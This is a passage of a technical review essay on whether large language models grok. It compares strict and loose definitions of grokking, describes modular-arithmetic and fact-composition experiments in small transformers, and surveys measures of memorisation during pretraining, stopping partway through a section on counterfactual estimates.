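# Whether large language models grok: comparing memorisation with benchmark scores over training

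## What grokking means and why single-pass training complicates it

Grokking is a pattern in which a neural network first fits its training examples, then performs badly on new examples of the same task for a long time, and then abruptly gets good at them. Researchers at OpenAI described it in 2022 in small networks learning arithmetic, and took the name from Robert Heinlein's word for deep, intuitive understanding. Researchers disagree about whether large language models also grok. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report that they do, whereas Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, holds that making a full-size language model grok would be impossibly expensive. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they use the word differently. The usual way of training language models also removes most of the quantities that the original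 definition relies on.

At each step of training a neural network, an algorithm computes the network's error on a small batch of examples and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce that error. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures the error as the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token, here in nats per token. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% on the correct token.

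Researchers keep some examples of a task out of training and test the network on these held-out examples to check whether what it has learned carries over to new cases. If performance on the training examples keeps improving while performance on the held-out ones gets worse, the network is overfitting. Researchers track these changes using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at particular points in training. They also test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule.

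Pretraining is the long first phase in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. The model usually makes a single pass, processing almost every text only once. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (October 2026) still described a single pass over a large web corpus as the assumption behind most pretraining. By contrast, the small networks in the original grokking experiments trained on the same few thousand examples many times.

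### The strict and the loose sense

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, introduced the term for cases in which, "long after severely overfitting, validation accuracy sometimes suddenly begins to increase" from chance level towards perfection. (Validation accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples.) This is grokking in the strict sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, puts it as a relation between two times:

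$$1 \ll t_{\text{train}} \ll t_{\text{test}}$$

Here $t_{\text{train}}$ is the step at which accuracy on the training examples becomes nearly perfect, and $t_{\text{test}}$ is the step at which accuracy on the held-out examples does. Grokking requires a large delay between the two, not just high final accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the threshold for "nearly perfect" is a measurement choice. The choice hardly matters for small arithmetic problems, because the two times are so far apart, but it matters much more for a language model.

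The loose sense of grokking doesn't require a delay between memorisation and generalisation. In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, the researchers Kaarel and Dmitry found that they meant different things by the word. Kaarel used it as Power and colleagues do, while Dmitry used it for any large, sudden improvement in generalisation, whether or not the network had memorised its training examples first. Dmitry conceded that this was non-standard and that a separate term might be better, but preferred it on the grounds that a network that learns a general rule before it finishes memorising does nothing mechanistically different in kind from one that learns the rule afterwards. Dmitry also had an experimental reason, because in most of the small networks that Dmitry and a colleague, Nina Rimsky, had trained on modular addition, generalisation improved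 rapidly long before training accuracy passed 50%.

That argument is fair if the aim is to learn how networks form general rules. It has a drawback for the question about language models, because the delay was the puzzling part. Dmitry also called the late cases surprising and treated delay as a property that grokking sometimes has.

The same training run can count as grokking in one sense and fail to count in the other. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) on 300 billion tokens. At successive checkpoints they recorded its loss on each individual token of a fixed held-out set. The loss on a given token typically sat on a high plateau, dropped over a limited stretch of training, and then settled on a lower plateau. They described each token's path with an S-shaped curve,

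$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i(a - \tau_i))],$$

in which $a$ is the training step, $\sigma$ the logistic function, $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ the final plateau, $\Delta_i$ the size of the drop, $\tau_i$ the step at its centre and $\lambda_i$ its steepness. When they repeated the training with different random seeds, the same token dropped at about the same time, so the drops are not just noise in one run. The average over all tokens nonetheless fell smoothly, because different tokens drop at different times. Across more than 110 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the distribution of these drop times accounted for most of the shape of the overall loss curve.

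These results show language models grokking constantly in the loose sense, but not in the strict sense. The overall loss was still falling while the individual drops took place, so there was no point at which the model had finished fitting its training text and a delay could begin. The loose sense is also rather uninformative. If nearly every token that a model learns to predict counts as an instance of grokking, the word no longer identifies anything unusual about the model. An S-shaped curve can also describe a gradual change as well as an abrupt one, depending on $\lambda_i$, and Wang and colleagues use it as a simple description without claiming that learning follows it exactly.

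### Five conditions

The strict definition packs several requirements together, and it helps to separate them, because language models meet some and not others.

1. **The network fits its training examples.** In the best-known run of Power and colleagues, on division modulo 97, training accuracy came close to perfect in under a thousand steps.
2. **Held-out examples of the same task stay near chance.** Power and colleagues split one table of equations at random into a training part and a held-out part, so the two parts differ in nothing except the draw.
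3. **The delay is long compared with the time taken to fit.** In the division run it took close to a million steps for held-out accuracy to catch up.
4. **The rise is abrupt.** A slow improvement that merely finishes late does not qualify.
5. **No new relevant data arrives during the delay.** Power and colleagues had no need to state this, because their training set was fixed from the start.

Much of the interest in grokking comes from the requirement that the network receive no new data. If a network improves late in training without new data, it must have reorganised what it had already learned, whereas a network that kept receiving new examples may simply have learned from them.

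Researchers treat several of these requirements as matters of degree. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), people usually consider a case more "grokking-like" the longer the delay, the closer training performance comes to perfect (rather than stalling at some arbitrary level), and the more abrupt the jump. Whether the model must fit the training examples perfectly is contested. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a linear network learning a task with built-in randomness, which such a network cannot memorise. Its training error levelled off with the held-out error well above it, and much later both fell abruptly to the lowest level that the task's randomness allows. This suggests that the gap between training and held-out error can close late and suddenly without any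 memorised solution, at least in a network this simple.

Meeting all five conditions would also not establish why held-out accuracy rose late. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) distinguishes reaching high training accuracy, learning the useful feature and reaching high held-out accuracy, and notes that the delays between these events can have different causes even when the learning curves look similar. In the mathematical model it analyses, a network can have very nearly learned the right feature while its remaining fit to irrelevant detail keeps held-out accuracy low. In such a case, held-out accuracy jumps when that remaining fit fades, after the network has learned most of the feature.

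### What a single pass changes

Single-pass pretraining puts most of these conditions under strain, starting with the gap between training and held-out performance. Let $\theta_t$ be the model's weights at step $t$, and $B_t$ the batch of text that it processes at that step. The algorithm computes the loss on $B_t$ first and adjusts the weights afterwards. If no text repeats, $B_t$ has had no influence on $\theta_t$. It is, for the moment, unseen text. So if the held-out text comes from the same source, the two losses agree on average:

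$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{loss}(B_t;\,\theta_t)] = \text{loss on held-out text}(\theta_t).$$

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the smoothed training loss in place of the test loss to work out how large a model to train for a given amount of compute. They reasoned that it is an unbiased estimate of the test loss as long as a run uses fewer tokens than the corpus contains. *Predictable Scale* (2025) checked this substitution over a grid of learning rates and batch sizes, and found the lowest training loss (2.279) and the lowest validation loss (2.038) at the same settings. The validation loss was lower than the training loss, which is the reverse of what overfitting produces.

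Grokking in the strict sense requires a large gap between training and validation performance that later closes, and single-pass training produces hardly any gap. Power and colleagues found that the training and validation curves tracked each other more closely with larger training sets. A run in which every batch is new is the extreme case of this trend.

A model may still memorise text during a single pass. The ordinary training log would not show this, because it records the loss on each text just before the model learns from it. A later checkpoint may well give that text a lower loss than comparable text it has never processed, but to find out, a researcher has to measure the checkpoint's loss on both.

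When developers do repeat data, the gap between training and held-out performance returns. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) abandoned training loss as a measure because models trained on fewer distinct tokens reached a better training loss by overfitting. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) followed one language model through 100 epochs, or passes over the same text. Validation loss reached its minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose for the rest of the run.

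That curve looks like the first half of a grokking curve, and the second half might have appeared with longer training. The run lasted only about six times as long as it took to reach the minimum. In the division experiment, the delay was about a thousand times the fitting time, and validation loss also climbed, from about step 100 to about step 100,000, before it began to fall again. Few developers would pay to train long enough to see whether the loss falls again, and those who repeat data try to suppress overfitting. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* found that smaller batches than usual gave the best validation loss, probably because the noisier updates reduce overfitting. A commercial run is therefore unlikely to include a long overfitted phase, whether or not it repeats its data.

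It is also unclear when a language model has "fitted" its text. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the final loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens as

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated from their runs. The two fractions shrink as the model and the data grow. $E$ does not. It stands for the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty about the next word that would remain for an ideal predictor. An equation such as 3 + 5 has one right answer, so a network can drive its loss on a table of equations to zero. Most sentences have many reasonable continuations, and a model that processes each sentence once cannot get below $E$ on average. There is no natural finishing line at which fitting ends and the delay starts, and each study has to draw its own.

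Li and colleagues count a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it has become small and stays close to its final value. They acknowledge that in near single-pass training, the loss on a text may settle before the model has processed that text. Replay of the text cannot explain this, so they attribute it to the model combining things it learned elsewhere, and they grant that earlier work might have called this generalisation. In such cases, what they count as memorisation, which is supposed to come before generalisation, may itself be a form of generalisation.

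The test also differs. Power and colleagues tested their networks on more equations from the same table, whereas a language model trains on next-token prediction and is then scored on benchmark questions, often after further training to follow instructions. Li and colleagues give this mismatch as one of their reasons for adapting the definition, and say that it makes the conventional comparison of training and test performance invalid. A benchmark score can lag behind the training loss simply because the loss does not measure how well the model answers exam questions.

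Another condition for grokking is that the relevant data stay fixed during the delay. The other conditions are vaguer, but an ordinary single-pass run clearly fails this one. After the loss on a group of mathematical texts levels off, and before the model starts to answer related questions correctly, the model continues to process new text, some of it mathematical. Nobody can hold the relevant data fixed during this period without changing the training run.

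Li and colleagues looked for a related phenomenon, which they call "local grokking", in the checkpoints of OLMoE, an openly released language model. They define it as a late benchmark gain on one group of questions after the loss on a matched group of training texts has settled. As in the original phenomenon, the gain is delayed and sharp. However, the training loss only has to settle, even if the model has not fitted the texts, and the texts and questions need not share a task or come from a fixed dataset. Goedecke, in the blog essay *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, takes their results to illustrate how hard it is to tell grokking from generalisation. Language models obviously learn to generalise during training, and they plausibly need memorised material to generalise from. If so, ordinary generalisation would also follow memorisation and look like grokking on a chart.

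### What hangs on the answer

In a 2024 essay, the pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks the question matters because it could lead to a different way of building AI. The essay starts from the observation that language models memorise far more than people do yet make errors that people would not. It mainly compares the human brain with GPT-3, which was released in 2020.

 

Gwern suspects that ordinary training settles into the nearest solution that memorises well, and that a better one lies further off. To reach it, Gwern proposes training an overparameterised network, one with far more weights than its data would seem to need, on a small, diverse and heavily filtered body of text. The network would have more than 10 trillion weights, possibly more than 100 trillion, and the text would be on the order of 100 million words. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights,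 would swing repeatedly between high and low values. The high phases should "catapult" the network out of memorising solutions until it lands on one that generalises more like people do. The model would score poorly until near the end of training.

Gwern rates the essay's confidence "unlikely" and its importance 10, and suggests starting with a small trial. Researchers would train small models on arithmetic, test them only on the hardest 0.1% of problems, and see whether the new training method makes errors fall faster with scale. Gwern also connects the idea to AI safety, arguing that a model that had truly generalised from writing about morality would keep doing the right things in unfamiliar situations, though this would not solve the alignment problem in general.

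Goedecke takes the claim that language models "don't grok" to mean that at least one more giant leap in generalisation is still to come. Checkpoints from an ordinary training run cannot refute this, because they record only the leaps that happened during that run. As some evidence against the claim, Goedecke notes that BabyLM, a yearly challenge to train strong models on very little text, has produced no such leap in four years, and that an attempt to train a 9-billion-parameter model on limited data did not produce one either. Goedecke thinks Gwern would probably reply that these models were far too small.

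In an online discussion of whether language models can reason, Daniel Tan suggested that a model can reason in a general way about a problem if and only if it has grokked that problem. Tan defines grokking as having learned the underlying rules that generate the data, and reasoning as applying a set of rules to reach an answer, so the two nearly coincide. The other participant inferred that, since grokking takes so much training, general reasoning should appear only on problems that are small, simple and common in the training text. That participant also suggested that grokking might be sufficient for general reasoning without being necessary. Tan's definition doesn't specify when or how suddenly a model learns the rules, so a lag between two curves could neither confirm nor refute grokking in this sense. A test would have to establish which rule the model applies. Tan was also highly uncertain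 whether a model can grok reasoning in natural language at all.

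## What unambiguous grokking looks like in small models

Nobody disputes that small networks can grok in the strict sense. Most of the evidence comes from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 60 + 60 = 7 modulo 113. The full table of sums modulo 113 has only 12,769 entries, so researchers can train a network on some of them for as long as they like and test it on the rest.

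### Filling in the table

Power and colleagues used two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters. Today's language models are also built on transformers. Each number was given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes before 6, and the network had to learn each number's properties from the equations containing it. In the division run, the training half of the table contained 4,656 equations, and held-out accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000.

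They chose the settings for that run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. In particular, they left out weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Most of their other runs used it, and with it the networks needed less than half as much data to generalise as with most of the alternatives tried.

The delay also depends on how much of the table the network trains on. When networks learned to combine permutations of five objects from 25–30% of the table, a 1% decrease in training data raised the median time to 99% held-out accuracy by 40–50%. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. On some operations, networks never generalised during training. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, they memorised their examples but did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table in training.

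### The general solution grows before accuracy jumps

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, with strong weight decay and the full training set in every batch. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

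The finished network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. It represents $a$ and $b$ by sines and cosines at a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, combines these using trigonometric identities, and scores each candidate answer $c$ with a weighted version of

$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

When $c$ is the right answer, every cosine in the sum equals 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines are out of step and largely cancel. The main network used five frequencies. Removing any one of them from its output increased the loss substantially, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%, which is unusually direct evidence of how a network solves a task.

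Knowing the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier checkpoints and look for them. They defined two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it tracks how good the general solution is by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the five frequencies are missing, so it tracks how well the network can do by memorisation. Training then split into three phases:

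- Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400). Training loss and excluded loss fell together, while restricted loss stayed high. The network was fitting its examples without the five frequencies.
- Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400). Training and held-out loss barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was coming to rely on the general solution for examples that it had already memorised. (A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular computation.)
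- Clean-up (9,400 to 14,000). The weights shrank sharply, the remains of the memorised solution disappeared, and held-out loss suddenly dropped.

The general solution therefore formed over thousands of epochs with no sign of it in the ordinary accuracy curves. Held-out accuracy jumped only during clean-up because high accuracy requires both a general solution and no memorised answers interfering with it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same three phases, partly overlapping, in networks that learned other kinds of mathematical operation.

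The length of the delay varies much more than this sequence does. *ExPLAIND* (2025) also used addition modulo 113, but with a different training setup. Its network fitted the training data at around step 800 and reached 100% held-out accuracy at step 1,939, so the delay was somewhat longer than the fitting time, not a thousand times longer.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely. It also notes that researchers typically derive the measures from the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This is a serious obstacle for language models, because nobody knows the finished mechanism for most skills. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, even in their own small network.

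### Why memorisation comes first and then gives way

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the sequence as a competition between a memorising solution and a general one. With weight decay, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the decay. Once the network gets every training example right, it can still reduce the prediction loss by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. The second term penalises large weights. If two solutions both fit the training data, training gradually shifts towards the one that reaches the same confidence with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues call that solution more efficient.

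A memorising solution must store something for each example, so it uses more of the network's capacity as the training set grows. A general rule uses the same amount for 1,000 examples as for 10,000. There should then be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Below that size, memorisation is more efficient, so training should not favour a switch to the general rule.

For a delay to occur, the general solution must be slower to learn as well as more efficient. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two lookup tables, a general one that gave correct answers on held-out examples and another that gave wrong ones. A training algorithm could adjust the strength of each table. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation reproduced grokking. When it was less efficient, held-out loss never fell. When both tables were equally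 quick to learn, held-out loss fell along with training loss from the start, as in ordinary generalisation.

The best evidence for this account is that Varma and colleagues used it to predict two behaviours that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. When they continued training a grokked network on a dataset below the critical size, it went back to memorising and its held-out accuracy collapsed ("ungrokking"). With datasets near the critical size, some networks' held-out accuracy rose late and only partway, to 83% in one case ("semi-grokking").

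Weight decay itself is less clearly necessary. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a technique that discourages overfitting). But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division run, and Dmitry, in his dialogue with Kaarel, calls its supposed necessity "a persistent myth". In his experiments with Nina Rimsky, well-designed networks often generalised immediately without it. The choice of training algorithm and a fairly high learning rate made a large difference beyond speeding up training. Dmitry suggests that starting from small weights can have an effect similar to weight decay, because the algorithm then reaches small-weight solutions first.

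In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also link grokking to the size of a network's weights. Training loss is typically L-shaped when plotted against weight size, while held-out loss is U-shaped, so a network with overly large weights can fit its training data without generalising. Using this relationship, they induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Grokking can therefore occur outside arithmetic, but whether it appears depends heavily on the training setup.

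### How much data, and how large a network

If memorisation gets harder with more data, the size of the network should matter too, because a larger network can memorise more. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on addition modulo 113, varying both network size and the amount of training data. Larger networks needed less data to grok. A network of width 64 (the number of values it uses to represent each token) reached near-perfect held-out accuracy with 3,000 training examples, whereas one of width 32 needed 4,000. With only 2,600 examples, the network of width 32 memorised them all but never generalised.

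A network of width 8 could not memorise all 3,000 examples. It first memorised some of them, without success on the held-out examples, and later improved on both sets together. Huang and colleagues call this "progression". On a chart of held-out accuracy alone, it looks like grokking. But the weights grow during progression, because training is still reducing the network's errors on the training examples, whereas they shrink during grokking. Progression seems a closer analogy than grokking for a language model whose training loss is still falling when a benchmark score rises.

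Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tried to predict the network size at which a delay appears. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the division table for various primes $p$, with ten random seeds for each configuration in the main experiment, and measured two times:

- $T_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of epochs until held-out accuracy on division reaches 99%.
- $T_{\text{mem}}$ is the number of epochs that the same network needs to fit 99% of a set of random labels carrying as much information as the division training set. Random labels have no rule behind them, so the network can only memorise.

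Small networks generalised sooner than they could memorise, and showed no delay. This held even for networks with enough estimated capacity to memorise the whole training set, so that capacity is not sufficient for grokking. The time to memorise, $T_{\text{mem}}$, and the time to generalise, $T_{\text{gen}}$, both fell as the networks got larger, but $T_{\text{mem}}$ fell faster. Roughly where the two curves crossed, networks began to memorise first and generalise later. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the network size at the crossing had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which the delay began, though the delay began in networks about 32% smaller than the crossing predicted. This is weaker evidence than an independent forecast would be, because $T_{\text{gen}}$ and the delay come from the same training runs.

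They summarised the two times with fitted formulas,

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx B\,e^{\gamma f}, \qquad T_{\text{gen}} \approx A\,p^{a}P^{-b},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $f$ is the fraction of the network's capacity that the training set would fill, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger prime means a larger table, which raises $f$ and slows memorisation. Above a prime of about 168 (with a 95% interval from 149 to 193), the two curves no longer cross, so no network of any size should grok consistently. The experiments roughly bore this out. Song and Ye still found five network sizes that showed a delay in all ten runs at the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

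The delay goes away with enough data. Nanda and colleagues had likewise found that enough data closed the gap between training and held-out loss, and Song and Ye extend this finding across network sizes. This weakens the case for a simple extrapolation from arithmetic to a model trained on trillions of tokens.

However, their standard for grokking is lenient, since they count any delay of at least one epoch between 99% training accuracy and 98% held-out accuracy. In each of the 24 configurations that they re-ran to check reproducibility, at least one seed had a delay of 16 epochs or fewer. They also measured training accuracy while dropout was randomly disabling parts of the network, but measured held-out accuracy with dropout off. In the random-label runs, measuring training accuracy after each epoch with dropout off made memorisation appear two to fourteen times faster. Whether a run shows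 a delay therefore depends partly on how accuracy is measured, even in a tiny network on a fully known task.

### A delay that depends on the test items

Models other than deep neural networks can also generalise late. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. They also induced it on arithmetic-like data by adding irrelevant inputs.

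*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) analyses a still simpler case, a classifier that separates two groups of points with a straight boundary. The classifier computes $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$ and assigns the point to one group if the result is positive and to the other if it is negative. In this setup the best boundary passes through the origin, so the learned boundary's distance from the origin, $|b|/\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$, measures how far off it is.

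At first, all the training points influence the boundary, and with equally large groups it stays close to the right place. Later, the points nearest to the boundary (the support vectors) dominate. If one group has more of them, they push the boundary away from the origin, and accuracy on difficult points gets worse. Finally $b$ settles at a value $b_\infty$ while $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$ keeps growing, but only logarithmically, so the boundary creeps back:

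$$\text{distance}(t) \approx \frac{\gamma\,|b_\infty|}{2\log t},$$

where $\gamma$ is the width of the gap between the groups. Because of the logarithm, a modest imbalance among the support vectors can cost an enormous number of extra steps.

On test points drawn in the same way as the training points, accuracy reached 100% within about 100 epochs. On test points chosen to lie close to the boundary, it rose, fell, and recovered only after about 100,000 epochs. Vedantam and colleagues say they do not observe grokking in its usual form, and the mechanism is different, because the model does not replace a memorised solution with a general rule. But the result shows that changing only the test items can make the same model appear to succeed much later. When the researchers trained a deeper network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s, the boundary at its output moved in a similar way, yet ordinary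 test accuracy stayed near 100% throughout.

### From sums to facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to what people want language models to do. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 random facts about each, and trained an eight-layer transformer to combine two facts in one step. For example, from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it should complete "Barack's wife was born in" with 1964. The training set contained all the single facts and a random selection of the two-fact combinations, and the test used other combinations.

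The model passed 99% training accuracy at about 14,000 steps, and until then its best held-out accuracy was 9.2%. Held-out accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. This is grokking in the strict sense, on a task that somewhat resembles reasoning.

The delay depended on the ratio of combined facts to single facts in training. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% held-out accuracy before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio barely changed the delay, so Wang and colleagues argue that the critical factor is the data's distribution, not its size. This would have been hard to see in modular arithmetic, where adding equations also adds more examples for each number.

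Their explanation is again about efficiency. A memorising solution stores every combined fact separately, while the general one stores at most two copies of each single fact, one in the lower layers for the first step and one in the upper layers for the second. They examined the model's internals at successive checkpoints and found that the second step formed gradually in the upper layers during the delay.

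That structure also limits what the model learns. Wang and colleagues left 5% of the single facts out of every combination used in training. The model never learned to combine these facts with one another, even after 2 million steps, apparently because nothing in training required it to store them in the upper layers. On a different task, comparing the attributes of two entities, the models did generalise to such facts.

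*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) puts the threshold for slow generalisation at a ratio of about 3.6, and for faster generalisation at up to 18, but notes that these numbers depend on the architecture. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that share parameters across layers. It found that, on familiar kinds of data, models that had not grokked followed the same reasoning path as those that had, and it describes grokking as integrating memorised facts into an existing reasoning structure. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had inferred that their model mostly went directly from the question to a memorised answer before grokking. Both descriptions could be correct, since the architectures differ.

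### Memorisation that never gives way

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, report a case where very long training did not help. They trained character-level transformers to add and subtract single digits, but withheld the four expressions that combine 5 and 7 (5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5), then tested each model ten times on each of the four. The smallest successful model, with about 1,460 parameters, got all 40 attempts right, and every larger model got all 40 wrong. They then trained the largest, with 10.6 million parameters, for 1.5 million iterations, and it still got all 40 wrong.

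Barron and White conclude that in their setup memorisation was a stable solution that more training time alone could not change. I would put limited weight on this as evidence about large models in general. They did one run and tested it on four distinct questions. The learning rate started at one millionth, a thousandth of what Power and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues typically used, and Power and colleagues found that it needed to be within about a factor of ten of the right value. The training set contained only 196 expressions, so memorising it may have been more efficient than learning the rule. Varma and colleagues noted that when the set of possible inputs is small, even the complete set may fall below the critical size.

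The smallest model's success was also narrow. When Barron and White tried it on problems with numbers up to 19, it solved none of the new additions and 4.75% of the subtractions.

Their other negative result is probably more relevant to language models. When they added 50 facts about capital cities to the training data, no model of any size solved the held-out sums. Huang and colleagues had run a larger version of this test, mixing 3,000 modular additions with 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions that had random answers, which the network could only memorise. Networks then had to be about 1,570 times larger to solve held-out additions than when they were trained on addition alone. Web text also mixes rules with arbitrary facts, so a language model might need a lot of spare capacity before it learns some rules. But a threshold in model size would not by itself produce a late jump while one model trains.

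### Many passes over a known dataset

In the best of these experiments, researchers can observe all five conditions for strict grokking, because they know exactly what the network trained on and add nothing during the delay. The dataset and batch sizes also give rough counts of how many times each network trained on its examples. The count in the first row assumes a batch size of 512, which is the usual size for Power and colleagues.

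| Task | Passes to fit the training examples | Passes to near-perfect held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Division modulo 97 | under 110 | about 110,000 |
| Addition modulo 113 | up to 1,400 | about 10,000 |
| Combining two facts | about 23 | about 1,100 |

A single pass over web text is very different from this. The competition account also gives a reason to expect less grokking there. Memorising an example reduces the loss in these experiments because the same example comes back, but in a pass without repeats, memorising a text does little to reduce the loss on later texts.

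On the other hand, the same fact or sum can appear on thousands of web pages, slightly reworded. For some skills, one pass over the web may therefore amount to many passes over a small set of examples. A fact that appears often but is rarely combined with others also resembles the low-ratio data on which Wang and colleagues saw long delays. We can't tell from the small experiments how often this happens, because none of them involved training a model in one pass over mixed web text.

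## Measuring how much a language model has memorised during training

Single-pass pretraining has no equivalent of the training accuracy in the arithmetic experiments, so researchers need to choose another measure of memorisation to compare with benchmark scores. They mostly use four measures, which can give different results for the same text at the same checkpoint.

### Loss on a training text

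The cheapest measure is the loss on a text $x$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th. Li and colleagues' criterion of a small, settled loss relies on this measure.

A model can have a low loss on a passage and still be very unlikely to reproduce it. At a loss of 2.0 nats per token, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is about 0.135, and a 50-token passage has a probability of $e^{-100}$, or about 4 in $10^{44}$. A model that samples each token from its predicted probabilities therefore has no realistic chance of reproducing the passage. For an even chance, the loss would have to be about 0.014 nats per token.

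A model can also reach a loss close to 2.0 nats on text it has never processed, as the validation losses in *Predictable Scale* show. So a loss of this size can come entirely from learning the general patterns of ordinary text, without memorising anything about the passage.

Even a very low loss on a sequence doesn't show where the model learned it. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) examined fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Some sequences counted as memorised after fine-tuning already had a low loss before it. In a model from Pythia, a family of openly released models with public training data, these sequences also overlapped most with the pretraining text.

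### Word-for-word extraction

A stricter test is to give the model the start of a training text and see whether it continues word for word. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, call a training text $k$-extractable if the model reproduces its continuation from the preceding $k$ tokens. They used 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation, with the model always choosing its most probable next token ("greedy" generation). They also computed a memorisation score, the share of continuation tokens that match:

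$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\mathbf{1}\,[\,g_{32+i} = s_{32+i}\,],$$

where $s$ is the training text, $g$ is the generated text, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A text is extractable when its score is 1.

The score compares tokens position by position, so a small difference can lower it sharply. In one illustration, the true continuation is "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud" and the model produces "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax". The score is only 0.3, because the extra word "really" shifts every later word out of position. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) therefore count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the generated text into the true one.

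Exact matching also makes gradual learning look late and sudden. If a model gets each token right independently with 90% probability, it reproduces all 32 tokens only about 3% of the time. At 98%, it succeeds about half the time. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Pythia-1B. They followed sequences that were extractable at the end of training. The model predicted more than 80% of their continuation tokens correctly by step 10,000 of 143,000, but only about half of the sequences were extractable in full around halfway through training.

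The strict test can also give different results when repeated. Eichin and colleagues reran it on sequences that Biderman and colleagues had catalogued as memorised, and 10–20% failed. They attribute the failures to small numerical differences in hardware and software.

Extraction can also succeed without memorisation. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen. When they trained models on increasingly large sets of deduplicated web text, the extraction rate on training texts fell until it nearly equalled the rate on unseen texts. Generalisation could then explain every successful extraction. Treating extraction as memorisation assumes that the model could not have produced the continuation without having memorised it, which is reasonable for a long, unusual string but not for a short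 or formulaic one.

### Training with and without the text

The most direct definition compares a model that has trained on a text with the same model had it not done so. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write this as

$$\tau_{x,c} = Y_c(x;\,g) - Y_c(x;\,\infty).$$

Here $Y_c$ is how well the checkpoint at step $c$ predicts text $x$, measured by log-probability. The $g$ is the step when the model trained on $x$, and $\infty$ means the model never trained on $x$. A single training run gives only one of the two terms, so the other must be estimated.

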